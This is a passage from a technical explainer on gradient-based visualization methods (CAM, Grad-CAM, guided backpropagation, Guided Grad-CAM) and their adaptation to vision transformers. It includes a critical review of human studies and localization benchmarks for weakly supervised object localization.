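| No ReLU on the map | 74.98 |
| Deconvolution rule in the backward pass | 83.95 |

Two alternatives slightly beat the default. With 50,000 images, each figure varies by about 0.2 points by chance, so the difference between average and maximum means little, but the 1.46-point gain from absolute gradients is probably real.

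That gain does not make absolute gradients the better explanation. Taking absolute values turns evidence against a class into evidence for it. In the cat and dog network, the channel weights for "dog" become (0.25, 0.5) and the map becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with the ears as bright as the collar, although they lower the score for "dog". On a photograph with a single animal, such a map covers more of the animal and may yield a better box. On a photograph with two, it confuses them. ImageNet photographs mostly show one main object, so the measure hardly penalizes this.

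Leaving out the ReLU raises the error by 15 points. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that negative values tend to belong to other classes in the image. The scaling step may also play a part. If a program stretches the unrectified "dog" map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, the result is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the empty top right corner, where neither channel is active, appears at half strength.

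The last two variants change how the signal passes back through a ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation lets the signal through wherever the unit was active. The deconvolution rule lets through only positive signals, whether or not the unit was active. The guided rule lets through only positive signals at active units. The deconvolution rule's large localization error seems more likely to come from losing the record of which units were active than from discarding negative gradients, because the guided rule discards them too and its error is slightly below the default. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude from the deconvolution rule's poor result that negative gradients carry important information for telling classes apart. This may still be true, since the example maps with the guided rule were less class-discriminative than ordinary ones.

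### Maps of the evidence against a class

Reversing the sign of the gradients produces what Selvaraju and colleagues call a counterfactual explanation. The weights become

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\left(-\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

and the remaining steps stay the same. The map then shows regions whose removal should make the network more confident in class $c$. For "cat" in the example network, the weights are (−0.75, 0.25), and the ReLU leaves 0.5 at the two collar positions. These are the values that the ordinary map set to zero, with their sign reversed.

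Selvaraju and colleagues illustrate the idea with the photograph of a cat and a dog but do not test whether removing the highlighted regions has the predicted effect. The maps can also change when the same number is added to every classifier weight. Adding 1, for example, brings the collar's weight for "cat" to zero, which leaves the counterfactual map blank. Using a probability as the target avoids this problem here as well.

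Sorting the channels by weight gives an explanation in words if each channel is labelled with a visual concept. Selvaraju and colleagues used an existing method to label the channels of a VGG-16 trained on scenes, then listed the channels with the five highest and five lowest weights for an image. For a bookshop, channels for books and shelves ranked highest, and channels for sky, road, water and cars ranked lowest. A low weight means that activity in that channel would have lowered the score, not that the network found a car in the bookshop.

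### Captions and answers to questions

The target can be any output that the network computes from the feature maps by differentiable steps, not only a class score, so Grad-CAM can also be applied to models that produce text.

For image captioning, Selvaraju and colleagues used a model in which VGG-16 processes the image and a recurrent network generates a caption. They took the gradient of the caption's log probability with respect to the last convolutional layer. For a caption that mentions a man and a pizza, the map covers both but not a nearby woman whom the caption doesn't mention.

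The log probability of a caption is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. The channel weights for the caption are therefore also sums over its words, and the map combines the evidence for every word, including words such as "a" and "with". To check the maps, Selvaraju and colleagues used another model to generate captions for boxed regions of an image, then computed the whole-image model's Grad-CAM map for each caption. The mean value inside the box was 3.27 times the mean outside, compared with a ratio of 1 for a uniform map.

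Maps for single words did less well. On 1,000 photographs, the highest point of the map for a word such as "bike" or "bench" fell on an object of the right category in 30% of cases.

Visual question answering is simpler, because the models of that time chose from a fixed list of about 1,000 answers, and the score of an answer can take the place of the class score. When one model was asked the colour of a fire hydrant with a yellow cap, the Grad-CAM map covered the lower part of the hydrant for the answer "red", the cap for "yellow", and the whole hydrant for "yellow and red". Grad-CAM maps for this model had a rank correlation of 0.60 with its occlusion maps, compared with 0.42 for guided backpropagation. Their correlation with maps of where people looked to answer the question was only 0.136. A model may rely on regions that people ignore, so this low figure is consistent with the higher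 correlation with occlusion maps.

### Replacing the feature maps in a vision transformer

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps in the original sense. A common type divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, called a token. Each attention layer updates every token with a weighted sum of information from all tokens, and does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. An extra class token collects information from the patches, and the classifier uses only this token.

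Grad-CAM does not run on such a model without changes, as *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) points out. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, examined 175 papers that had made such changes and found two main approaches:

- **Token features.** Drop the class token and put the 196 patch tokens back in their places on the 14 × 14 grid. The first number of every token then forms one grid, the second number another, and so on. These grids serve as feature maps, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.
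- **Attention maps.** Take the weights with which the class token draws on each patch. They form one 14 × 14 grid per head, and the heads serve as channels.

A map made from token features shows which patch features contribute to the score, while one made from attention weights shows how the class token's attention to the patches contributes. Both correspond less closely to specific image locations than a convolutional feature map does, because each attention layer mixes information from the whole image into every token.

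Using the last layer, as usually advised, can fail completely here. After the last attention step, patch tokens no longer influence the class token, so the score's gradient with respect to them is zero and the map is blank. The input to that step still has a nonzero gradient, and a widely used software library takes its features from there. In examples from an ordinary vision transformer, Wall and colleagues found that intermediate layers often gave more plausible maps than the final one. Some maps covered the dog in the photograph, others covered its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the expected result.

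Twelve layers, six places within each layer and two ways of averaging gradients give 144 possible maps for one image and one class. An author who tries several and prints the most convincing one has chosen the explanation that best fits expectations. Wall and colleagues do not say which option is best and did not intend their examples to settle that.

### How well the adapted maps work

CLIP uses an image encoder and a text encoder to score how well a text matches an image. In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied Grad-CAM to CLIP, with this matching score as the target and the patch tokens of the second-to-last layer as feature maps. The resulting maps marked the object named in the text but also many unrelated points in the background. *Grad-ECLIP* concludes that the layer features of vision transformers are unsuitable for CAM methods.

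The conclusion is broader than the experiment, which tested only one of many possible variants. Zhao and colleagues also tried a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder, and Grad-CAM again highlighted the object with a noisy background, so the transformer may not be the only cause.

Their alternative method returns to the idea behind CAM. In the last attention layer, the class token receives the sum $\sum_i a_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the information from patch $i$ and $a_i$ its attention weight. This is an average over positions like global average pooling, except that the positions have unequal weights. The matching score then splits approximately into one contribution per patch:

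$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k g_k\, a_i\, v_{ik}\Big)$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient of the score with respect to channel $k$ of the class token's attention output. Because CLIP's attention weights concentrate on very few patches, Zhao and colleagues replace the weight $a_i$ with a less concentrated measure of similarity between the class token and the patch. This makes the map more complete, but its values are no longer the contributions defined at the start of the derivation.

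Two tests compared the methods by measuring CLIP's accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet images as pixels were removed, in one test, or added, in the other, in the order given by each method's map. Taking both tests together, the new method did better than Grad-CAM and all the other methods compared.

Other work changes the target score. Wall and colleagues describe a 2023 method that segments images with CLIP and takes the score after a softmax over a set of text labels, so that the labels compete. Its developers also compared averaging the patch tokens with using the class token to represent the whole image. Averaging gave more complete and accurate regions, while the class token gave sharper ones. Averaging also makes the network more like those CAM was designed for.

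Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) used Grad-CAM in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* to study how CLIP connects attributes with objects. They describe the target as the probability of a text prompt in one place and as the similarity score in another. These two targets produce different maps, as the softmax formula shows.

### Models that combine images and text in one network

Some vision-language models contain cross-attention layers, in which each word of a text draws on the image patches. The attention weights of a single word form a grid over the image. To get a separate map for each word, one can average that word's gradients over the patches and use the result to weight the attention heads. Wall and colleagues did this with BLIP, a model that judges whether a text fits an image, for the caption "A dog on a white bed". The maps varied by word and layer. Middle layers tended to give well-localized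 maps, but in later layers the maps became diffuse or vanished.

For models that generate free text, one must also choose which score to use as the target, because an answer consists of many tokens (words or parts of words). *SurgXBench* (2025), a benchmark of vision-language models for surgery, uses the score of a single output token and computes its gradient with respect to the visual features in the language model's last layer. The paper presents the result as a soft measure of interpretability that may indicate where the model focuses while generating a word but does not fully capture the reasoning behind the answer.

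Most papers do not give enough detail to reproduce a transformer map. Of the 175 papers in the audit, 101 cited only the original Grad-CAM paper or other methods for convolutional networks, and 26 justified their adaptation or cited one made for transformers. The sample came from three collections of openly available papers, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. To make such maps reproducible, Wall and colleagues ask authors to state the layer and the exact quantity used as feature maps, the target and whether it precedes the softmax, how they treated the class token, how they averaged over tokens and heads, and how they arranged the result into an image.

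## Adding pixel detail with Guided Grad-CAM

A Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" can cover the cat in a photograph, but it is too coarse to show whether the stripes, ears or eyes raised the score. Guided backpropagation shows these in fine detail, but its images hardly change with the class, as Selvaraju and colleagues found when they compared "tiger cat" and "boxer". Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the two maps, which keeps the fine detail in the region that Grad-CAM highlights for the chosen class.

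### Three ways back through a ReLU

The plain gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation all send a signal from one output back to the image. Simonyan and colleagues showed that a deconvolution step and a backpropagation step are the same everywhere except at the ReLUs. If $x$ is a ReLU's input in the forward pass and $R$ is the signal that arrives from the layer above on the way back, the signal that continues towards the image is

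$$\text{plain gradient: } \mathbb{1}[x>0]\,R \qquad \text{deconvolution: } \max(0,R) \qquad \text{guided: } \mathbb{1}[x>0]\,\max(0,R)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[x>0]$ is 1 if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Four units cover all combinations of signs:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input $x$ in the forward pass | 2 | 3 | −1 | −4 |
| Signal $R$ from above | 5 | −2 | 4 | −3 |
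| Plain gradient | 5 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Deconvolution | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 2 was active and lowered the score, but only the plain gradient shows this. Unit 3 was inactive, so a small change to its input would not affect the score, yet deconvolution passes its signal on. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* justifies this on the grounds that feature maps are never negative after a ReLU, so their reconstructions shouldn't be either. That argument addresses the sign of the signal, but not whether the unit was active.

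Guided backpropagation came out of an attempt to do without pooling layers. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a network from convolutions alone and wanted to see which image patterns activated its units. Deconvolution normally records where the maximum was in each small neighbourhood of a pooling layer and sends the signal back to that place. Without these records, it failed to produce recognizable structure for the higher layers. Passing the signal back through a ReLU only where both the ReLU's input and the signal were positive fixed this, because the pattern of active ReLUs ties the result to the particular image. The new images were also cleaner than those from deconvolution in a network trained with max pooling, though the evidence is again a set of examples judged by eye.

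As Springenberg and colleagues point out, the guided image is not a gradient. Suppose units 1 and 2 both draw on the same pixel with a weight of 1. Through these two units, the true derivative of the score with respect to that pixel is 5 − 2 = 3, but the guided rule gives 5 because it drops the negative term. A pixel's value therefore no longer measures the change in the score per unit of brightness.

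A program can apply the guided rule at every ReLU or only at those in the convolutional layers. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested both variants. Anyone who publishes an image made with the rule should say which variant they used.

### Why the image hardly depends on the class

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that guided backpropagation mostly reconstructs the input image. They start with a small network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and one fully connected layer, all with random weights. Let $y_j$ be a patch of the image, $w_i$ a filter, and $V^c_{ij}$ the weight that connects the response of filter $i$ at patch $j$ to class $c$. Up to a constant factor, the guided image at patch $j$ is

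$$\sum_i \max(0, V^c_{ij})\;\mathbb{1}[w_i^\top y_j > 0]\; w_i$$

Guided backpropagation adds every filter that responded to a patch back at the patch's position, with a weight that is never negative. A filter responds when $w_i^\top y_j$ is positive, so the filters that respond resemble the patch a little on average. Their other differences are random and average out, so with many filters the sum approaches a scaled copy of the patch. Together, these copies rebuild the image. The class affects the result only through the weights $V^c_{ij}$, whose positive parts have the same average for every class.

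The plain gradient uses $V^c_{ij}$ in place of $\max(0, V^c_{ij})$. Half of these weights are negative, so the pasted filters cancel and leave noise.

The effect is strong when the filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand 3 × 3 colour filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In an experiment, guided backpropagation produced a recognizable cat from a network with 256 random 7 × 7 filters, but only noise from a fully connected network of the same depth with 4,096 hidden units.

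The proof assumes random filters, so it does not cover trained networks. For those, Nie and colleagues argue that the convolutional layers filter out some patches, such as those without edges, and that guided backpropagation recovers the rest. They also compared two units in the first fully connected layer of a trained VGG-16 and found that their incoming weights had very similar distributions. From this they infer that guided backpropagation produces nearly the same image from every unit in the layer, whatever the class. This inference is weak, because two sets of weights can have the same distribution and still emphasize different parts of the image.

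Their measurements support the conclusion better than that argument does. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they chose two class scores at random, computed an image for each score and measured the distance between the two computed images. The average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or deconvolution. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient changed considerably, while the guided image stayed almost the same.

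The result for the plain gradient contradicts Selvaraju and colleagues, who list it among the methods that produce nearly identical images for different classes. But large variation doesn't by itself make the plain gradient useful, because it also varied strongly between classes in a VGG-16 with random weights, where the classes mean nothing.

### Multiplying the two maps

Guided Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and two backward passes from the same class score. An ordinary backward pass gives the Grad-CAM map $L_c$. A second pass with the guided rule continues to the pixels and gives the guided image $B_c$. Bilinear interpolation, written $U$ here, enlarges the coarse map to the size of the image by averaging the nearest coarse values, with more weight on closer ones. The result at pixel $p$ is

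$$G_c(p) = U(L_c)(p)\cdot B_c(p)$$

Programs often replace the backward rule in the network's own ReLUs for the guided pass. They must restore the ordinary rule before computing the channel weights, because guided gradients make the coarse map less class-discriminative.

The cat and dog network shows what each factor does. Its Grad-CAM maps, each scaled to a maximum of 1, have a single 1 at the top left for "cat" and two along the bottom for "dog". For an image of only 3 × 3 pixels, with the coarse values at its corners, the enlarged maps are

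$$U(L_{\text{cat}}) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U(L_{\text{dog}}) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose guided backpropagation gives the same image for both classes:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 & 6 \\ 4 & 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 6 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The products are

$$G_{\text{cat}} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_{\text{dog}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 6 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

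The strong detail at the top right of $B$, with a value of 6, disappears from both products because both coarse maps are zero there. The left pixel in the middle row has a value of 2 in both products because it lies halfway between the two highlighted regions, so interpolation gives it half of each region's value. In a VGG network, where neighbouring coarse values are 16 pixels apart, a cat's ear in front of a dog's back can show up in the images for both animals.

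All the difference between the two products comes from the coarse maps, since

$$G_{\text{cat}} - G_{\text{dog}} = \big(U(L_{\text{cat}}) - U(L_{\text{dog}})\big)\cdot B$$

So multiplication makes the location class-specific but not the detail. Selvaraju and colleagues say the image for "tiger cat" identifies important features of that class, such as stripes, pointy ears and eyes. But ears and eyes would be just as useful for recognizing any other breed of cat. The stripes do set a tiger cat apart, but they would also appear in the image for another breed if its coarse map covered the same animal. Checking whether the network used the stripes would require removing them and recomputing the score. Randomization tests later raised a related doubt, because Guided Grad-CAM images changed little when random numbers replaced the weights in a network's upper layers.

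The product can also hide a region that the coarse map marked. If a network recognizes a boat by the smooth water around it, the Grad-CAM map may correctly cover the water. Guided backpropagation produces little signal there, because most first-layer filters in a trained network respond to edges. The product then leaves the water dark and shows any part of the hull inside the highlighted area, so a viewer would conclude that the network had recognized the boat by its hull. Printing the coarse map next to the product is therefore safer.

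Multiplying the two maps also makes the result look more concentrated without adding information. In the captioning test with boxed regions, the mean value inside the box was 2.32 times the mean outside for guided backpropagation, 3.27 times for Grad-CAM and 6.38 times for Guided Grad-CAM. If the first two maps varied independently inside the box and outside it, their product would have a ratio of about 2.32 × 3.27 = 7.6. Guided Grad-CAM's ratio is therefore about what multiplication alone would produce, or slightly less.

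Deconvolution can replace guided backpropagation in the product. Selvaraju and colleagues found the results similar but preferred guided backpropagation because deconvolution produced artifacts and was generally noisier. Nie and colleagues attribute deconvolution's texture-like patterns to max pooling, which selects mostly, but not exactly, the active units.

### Can people tell which class an image explains?

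Selvaraju and colleagues tested this with 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They used photographs from the Pascal VOC 2007 validation set that contained exactly two labelled categories, and AlexNet and VGG-16 networks adapted to that dataset. For each of 90 image-category pairs, they made four visualizations, 360 in total, and collected nine answers per visualization. The workers saw only the visualization, not the photograph, and had to say which of the two categories it depicted.

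| Visualization | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44 |
| Deconvolution | 53.33 |
| Deconvolution multiplied by Grad-CAM | 60.37 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23 |

An early version of the paper gives 61.23% for both products. The 60.37% in the table comes from the journal version.

The screen shown in Selvaraju and colleagues' preprint has only two answers, "Horse" and "Person", and according to the companion paper, the options were the two categories in the photograph. Guessing would therefore give 50% accuracy, and guided backpropagation did worse than that.

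Chance may explain why guided backpropagation scored below 50%. Each method received 810 answers, and 360 of those for guided backpropagation were correct, compared with 405 expected from guessing. If all the answers were independent, the standard error would be 1.8 percentage points, and the shortfall of 5.6 points would be hard to attribute to chance. But nine people looking at the same picture tend to agree. If they always agreed, there would be only 90 independent answers, the standard error would be 5.3 points, and chance could easily produce the shortfall. The actual standard error lies somewhere between these two values.

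The choice of categories could also affect the scores, and the versions of the paper describe it differently. According to the preprint, each photograph was visualized for one of its two categories. If that was more often the less conspicuous one, workers who simply named what stood out would score below 50%. According to the journal version, each photograph was visualized for both categories. If the two visualizations were identical, workers would score exactly 50% on average, because an answer that is right for one category is wrong for the other.

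The 16.8-point gain from guided backpropagation to Guided Grad-CAM is convincing even on the cautious assumption of 90 independent answers, but the 7-point gain for deconvolution is not. Even the best accuracy, 61.23%, is modest. If workers either recognized the category or guessed, that accuracy means they recognized it about 22% of the time.

The study measures whether a person can identify the target category from the picture, so a map that correctly highlights the water would score badly for the boat classifier.

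The study also doesn't show what the guided detail contributes. Workers did not see Grad-CAM maps alone, which would have been shapeless blobs without the photograph. A fairer comparison would use the photograph multiplied by the coarse map, which keeps the highlighted region visible and darkens the rest. If guided backpropagation mostly reconstructs the image, people should identify the category at least as well from the darkened photograph.

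The two categories in a photograph were also usually easy to tell apart by shape and position. Telling a tiger cat from another breed would have been a harder test of the detail. Selvaraju and colleagues ran a separate study on whether the pictures help people choose the more reliable of two networks. Neither study removed a highlighted detail to see whether the score fell.

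## Turning a map into a box and scoring it

To test whether a heatmap locates an object, a program turns the map into a box and compares that box with one a person has drawn. Most published scores for CAM and Grad-CAM come from such tests and depend heavily on how the program draws its box.

### From heatmap to box

Zhou and colleagues keep the pixels of the enlarged map whose values exceed 20% of the maximum. They then draw the smallest box that contains the largest connected region of these pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues do the same with a threshold of 15%.

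The usual measure of agreement between two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. In the ImageNet localization challenge, a prediction consists of a class and a box, and it is correct if the class is right and the IoU is at least 0.5. The network makes one prediction per image for the top-1 error and up to five for the top-5 error, where one correct prediction is enough.

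Suppose the map for "dog" on a 4 × 6 grid is strong on the head at the top left, weak on the body, and has one stray activation at the bottom right:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 6 & 10 & 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 5 & 8 & 3 & 3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 & 3 & 3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The true box covers the first five columns of the top three rows, or 15 cells. A threshold of 20% keeps every value above 2, which leaves a region of nine connected cells and the stray cell. The program discards the stray cell and draws a box around the region. This box covers 12 cells, all inside the true box, so the IoU is 12/15 = 0.8 and the prediction is a hit.

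A threshold of 40% keeps only the four cells of the head. Their box has an IoU of 4/15 = 0.27, which counts as a miss, although the map hasn't changed. If a map has negative values, scaling can also change the box, because some programs shift the minimum to zero before applying the threshold.

### ImageNet results from 2015 to 2019

The table gives localization errors, in percent, on the ImageNet validation images. The first six rows come from Zhou and colleagues and the last from Selvaraju and colleagues. "Rebuilt" refers to the networks that Zhou and colleagues altered and retrained for CAM.

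| Method and network | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| CAM, rebuilt GoogLeNet | 56.40 | 43.00 |
| The same with max pooling | 57.78 | 45.26 |
| CAM, original GoogLeNet | 60.09 | 49.34 |
| Plain gradient, GoogLeNet | 61.31 | 50.55 |
| CAM, rebuilt VGG | 57.20 | 45.14 |
| Plain gradient, VGG | 61.12 | 51.46 |
| Grad-CAM, original VGG-16 | 56.51 | 46.41 |

Average pooling beats max pooling by 2.3 points in the top-5 column. A small part of this gap comes from better classification, since a wrong class always counts as an error. Among images with the correct class in the top five, the share of hits is 65.7% with average pooling and 63.6% with max pooling.

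On the test set, the rebuilt GoogLeNet had a top-5 error of 42.9% with the basic procedure. Zhou and colleagues reduced this to 37.1% by using the five attempts for a tight and a loose box for each of the two highest-scoring classes and a loose box for the third. They chose this scheme because it helped on the validation images, so box labels did play a part in the result. A GoogLeNet trained with boxes reached 26.7%, which is 10.4 points lower than the five-box result and 16.2 points lower than the basic one. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but they also call their result remarkably close to the 34.2% of AlexNet, an older and weaker network, when trained with boxes.

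On VGG-16, Grad-CAM has the lower top-1 localization error and CAM the lower top-5 error. But Grad-CAM used the original network, with classification errors of 30.38% (top-1) and 10.89% (top-5), while CAM used a retrained version with errors of 33.40% and 12.20%. Dividing the correct localizations by the number of correctly classified images puts CAM ahead on both measures, by 64.3% to 62.5% for top-1 and 62.5% to 60.1% for top-5. This correction is rough, because the images that the weaker network classifies correctly may also be easier to localize. Still, Grad-CAM's top-1 advantage seems to come from the better classifier and not from better maps.

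For the original GoogLeNet, Selvaraju and colleagues list the same two errors for both methods, 60.09% and 49.34%. In theory, the methods should produce identical maps on this network, but not necessarily identical boxes if one thresholds the map at 20% and the other at 15%. The figures match those of Zhou and colleagues exactly, so they may not be a new measurement.

### Birds, segmentation and pointing

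Zhou and colleagues also drew boxes on the dataset of 200 bird species and scored them on location alone, ignoring the class. The box had an IoU of at least 0.5 in 41.0% of the images, compared with 5.5% by chance. Chance is a weak baseline here because photographers tend to center the bird.

Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel. *Seed, Expand and Constrain* (2016) trains a segmentation network using only image-level labels. It takes seeds, a few locations that very probably belong to the object, from CAM maps. Other terms in the training loss make the segments grow from the seeds and stop at visible edges. When Selvaraju and colleagues replaced the CAM seeds with Grad-CAM seeds from a standard VGG-16, the mean IoU on Pascal VOC 2012 rose from 44.6 to 49.6.

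However, *Seed, Expand and Constrain* reports 50.7 on the validation images with its own CAM seeds, slightly better than the result with Grad-CAM seeds. The lower CAM figure may come from a different training run or different processing of the masks, so the five-point gain is weak evidence that Grad-CAM gives better seeds.

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game, which scores a map without turning it into a box. The method receives the name of a category in the image, and its map scores a hit if the highest point falls within 15 pixels of an object of that category. On Pascal VOC 2007, CAM scored 80.8%, while always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5%. On a harder subset, with small objects and at least one other category in the image, CAM scored 61.9% and the centre scored 42.6%.

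The same paper's own method, c-MWP, did better than CAM. It traces the class score back through the network as a probability and subtracts the corresponding map for "not this class". It scored 53.8% with GoogLeNet on the cluttered photographs of Microsoft COCO, compared with 41.6% for CAM.

This order reversed when Selvaraju and colleagues changed the rule. They computed a map for each of the network's five highest-scoring classes and let the method reject a class if its map's maximum was below a threshold. Rejecting a class absent from the image counted as a hit. Under this rule, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30% on the GoogLeNet for COCO released with the c-MWP paper.

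The new rule mixes pointing with detecting whether a category is present. If two of the five classes are in the image, a method can score 60% by rejecting all five, without pointing at anything. Since CAM and Grad-CAM give the same map at the last layer of GoogLeNet, Grad-CAM would probably have lost under the original rule.

A method can also be good at pointing to an object but poor at drawing a box around it. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* reports a box test on ImageNet in which each method is given the class and uses its own threshold, tuned on separate images. c-MWP had an error of 57.0%, compared with 48.1% for CAM and 41.6% for the plain gradient. CAM had done slightly better than the plain gradient in Zhou and colleagues' test on the original GoogLeNet. A ranking of heatmap methods by localization therefore holds only for the task and the way of choosing the threshold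 used in the test.

### Why the maps stop at the head

Class activation maps tend to cover only the most distinctive part of an object. In Zhou and colleagues' examples, the maps for "hen" and "briard", a breed of dog, cover the animal's head, and the map for "barbell" covers the plates at the ends. *Seed, Expand and Constrain* reports that a map used as a seed for segmentation may mark only a person's face.

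This happens because training rewards the network for separating the right class from the others. A furry body raises the scores of a hundred dog breeds by similar amounts, so it does little to distinguish a briard from the rest, whereas the head does a lot. The network therefore gives the head a large contribution and the body a small one, which the threshold then removes.

Lowering the threshold brings the body back but can also bring in the background. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) shows that sometimes no threshold keeps the whole object and excludes the background. The paper treats an image as a set of patches, each showing one cue, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet or water. An ideal classifier would give each cue $M$ the value $p(\text{duck}\mid M)$, the probability that an image with this cue contains a duck. Suppose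 the values are 0.9 for the head, 0.6 for water and 0.4 for the feet, which are usually under water. Any threshold low enough to keep the feet also keeps the water.

A threshold can separate object and background perfectly only if the class is at least as probable given any cue on the object as given any cue in the background. This limit applies to a classifier whose probabilities are exactly right, so neither a better network nor more images of the same kind would remove it. Choe and colleagues suggest changing the mix of images to include more ducks with visible feet and more water without ducks.

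They suspect a related problem on the bird dataset. Because every image there contains a bird, recognizing birds in general doesn't lower a network's loss, so the network learns only the parts that distinguish species. They expect adding images without birds to help.

Pooling also affects coverage. *Seed, Expand and Constrain* trained its segmentation network with both kinds of pooling and found that max pooling made the objects too small and average pooling made them too large.

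Between 2017 and 2019, researchers introduced several methods to make the network respond to more of the object. Hide-and-Seek hides random patches of the training images. ACoL and ADL suppress the strongest activations during training so that the network must use other evidence. CutMix pastes patches from one image into another. By 2019, the reported top-1 localization accuracy had risen from CAM's 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet, and from 49.4% to 62.3% on birds.

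### How much of the progress was real

Choe and colleagues attribute most of this progress to how the methods were evaluated. Methods that suppress strong activations spread the map's values more evenly, so a fixed threshold of 20% keeps a larger region and produces a larger box. When each method uses its best threshold, the boxes are about equally good.

They also found that researchers had used box labels indirectly, though the methods are not supposed to have them. The new methods have settings of their own, such as how much to hide, and researchers chose these settings by checking localization on images with boxes, in some cases on the test images themselves. A method with more settings can benefit more from these labels.

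To compare methods more fairly, Choe and colleagues gave each one 30 random trials to choose its settings, using the same small set of images with boxes or object masks. They then scored only localization, for the correct class, at whichever threshold gave the most hits. The table shows averages over three networks. The first two columns are percentages of images with a hit. On OpenImages, which has object masks, the score is the average precision over pixels.

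| | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blob at the centre of every image | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Best of five later methods | 63.8 | 70.8 | 59.5 |
| Network trained on the boxes or masks | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |

No later method was clearly better than CAM on all three datasets, and the best overall gain was 0.2 points. The last row is more damaging to these methods, because it comes from a simple network trained directly on the labelled images, five to ten per class, that the others had used only for tuning. For anyone with even a few boxes, training on them is probably the better choice. Choe and colleagues repeat both findings in the journal version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020).

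The blob at the centre uses no network, yet it scores 59.7%, more than the 41.0% in the early bird result, which Zhou and colleagues compared with chance. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the blob had the best possible threshold and CAM had a fixed one. But a localization method looks much better when compared with chance than when compared with the blob.

### Tuning without box labels

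Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues object that this protocol still uses information a real user would lack (*A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, 2024; WACV 2025). Someone with only image labels cannot tune settings on boxes, let alone pick the best threshold on the test set.

They measured how CAM's hit rate changes without box labels. On birds with a ResNet-50, CAM scored 70.4% when box labels were used to choose both the model and the threshold. Choosing the model by its classification accuracy instead lowered this to 67.0%. Also setting the threshold with Otsu's method, which splits each map's values into two groups that are as uniform as possible, lowered it to 33.0%. On ImageNet, the same two changes lowered the rate from 64.1% to 61.5% and then to 46.3%. Most of the loss on both datasets came from the change in threshold.

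Their remedy is to let other software draw boxes on the validation images. They tried three sources:

- Selective Search, which merges similar neighbouring regions and needs no training.
- A region proposal network, which has learned from boxes on other datasets.
- CLIP, the image-text matching model.

The first two propose many boxes per image, and the peak of a CAM map helps select one. The selected boxes are then used to choose both the model and a single threshold for all test images. On birds, CAM reached 68.9% hits with boxes from the region proposal network and 68.0% with those from CLIP, close to the result with real boxes. With Selective Search, it reached only 22.8%.

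The protocol works if the substitute boxes are good, but the models that produce them needed supervision of their own. The region proposal network learned from hand-drawn boxes, and CLIP learned from millions of image-text pairs. CLIP's boxes had a mean IoU of 68.8 with the true boxes on the bird validation images, while the tuned CAM model reached 56.7 on the test images. On ImageNet, the figures were 64.4 and 57.9. Even allowing for the different images, CLIP seems to locate objects better than the CAM model it is used to tune, so a user who only wants boxes could use CLIP's.

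Choe and colleagues and Murtaza and colleagues also disagree about when to stop training. Localization often peaks early and then declines while classification keeps improving. Choe and colleagues regard the early peak as noise and recommend the final model. Murtaza and colleagues use their substitute boxes to stop near the peak. In their bird experiments, localization rose, peaked and declined similarly whether they measured it with real or substitute boxes, which suggests the peak is not only noise.

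A single IoU threshold also hides differences in quality, because at a threshold of 0.5 a box with an IoU of 0.501 counts as much as a perfect one. On birds, the best method that Murtaza and colleagues tested, SAT, had a hit rate of 92.1% but a mean IoU of only 0.737. They recommend reporting the mean IoU. Choe and colleagues had already proposed averaging the hit rate over IoU thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

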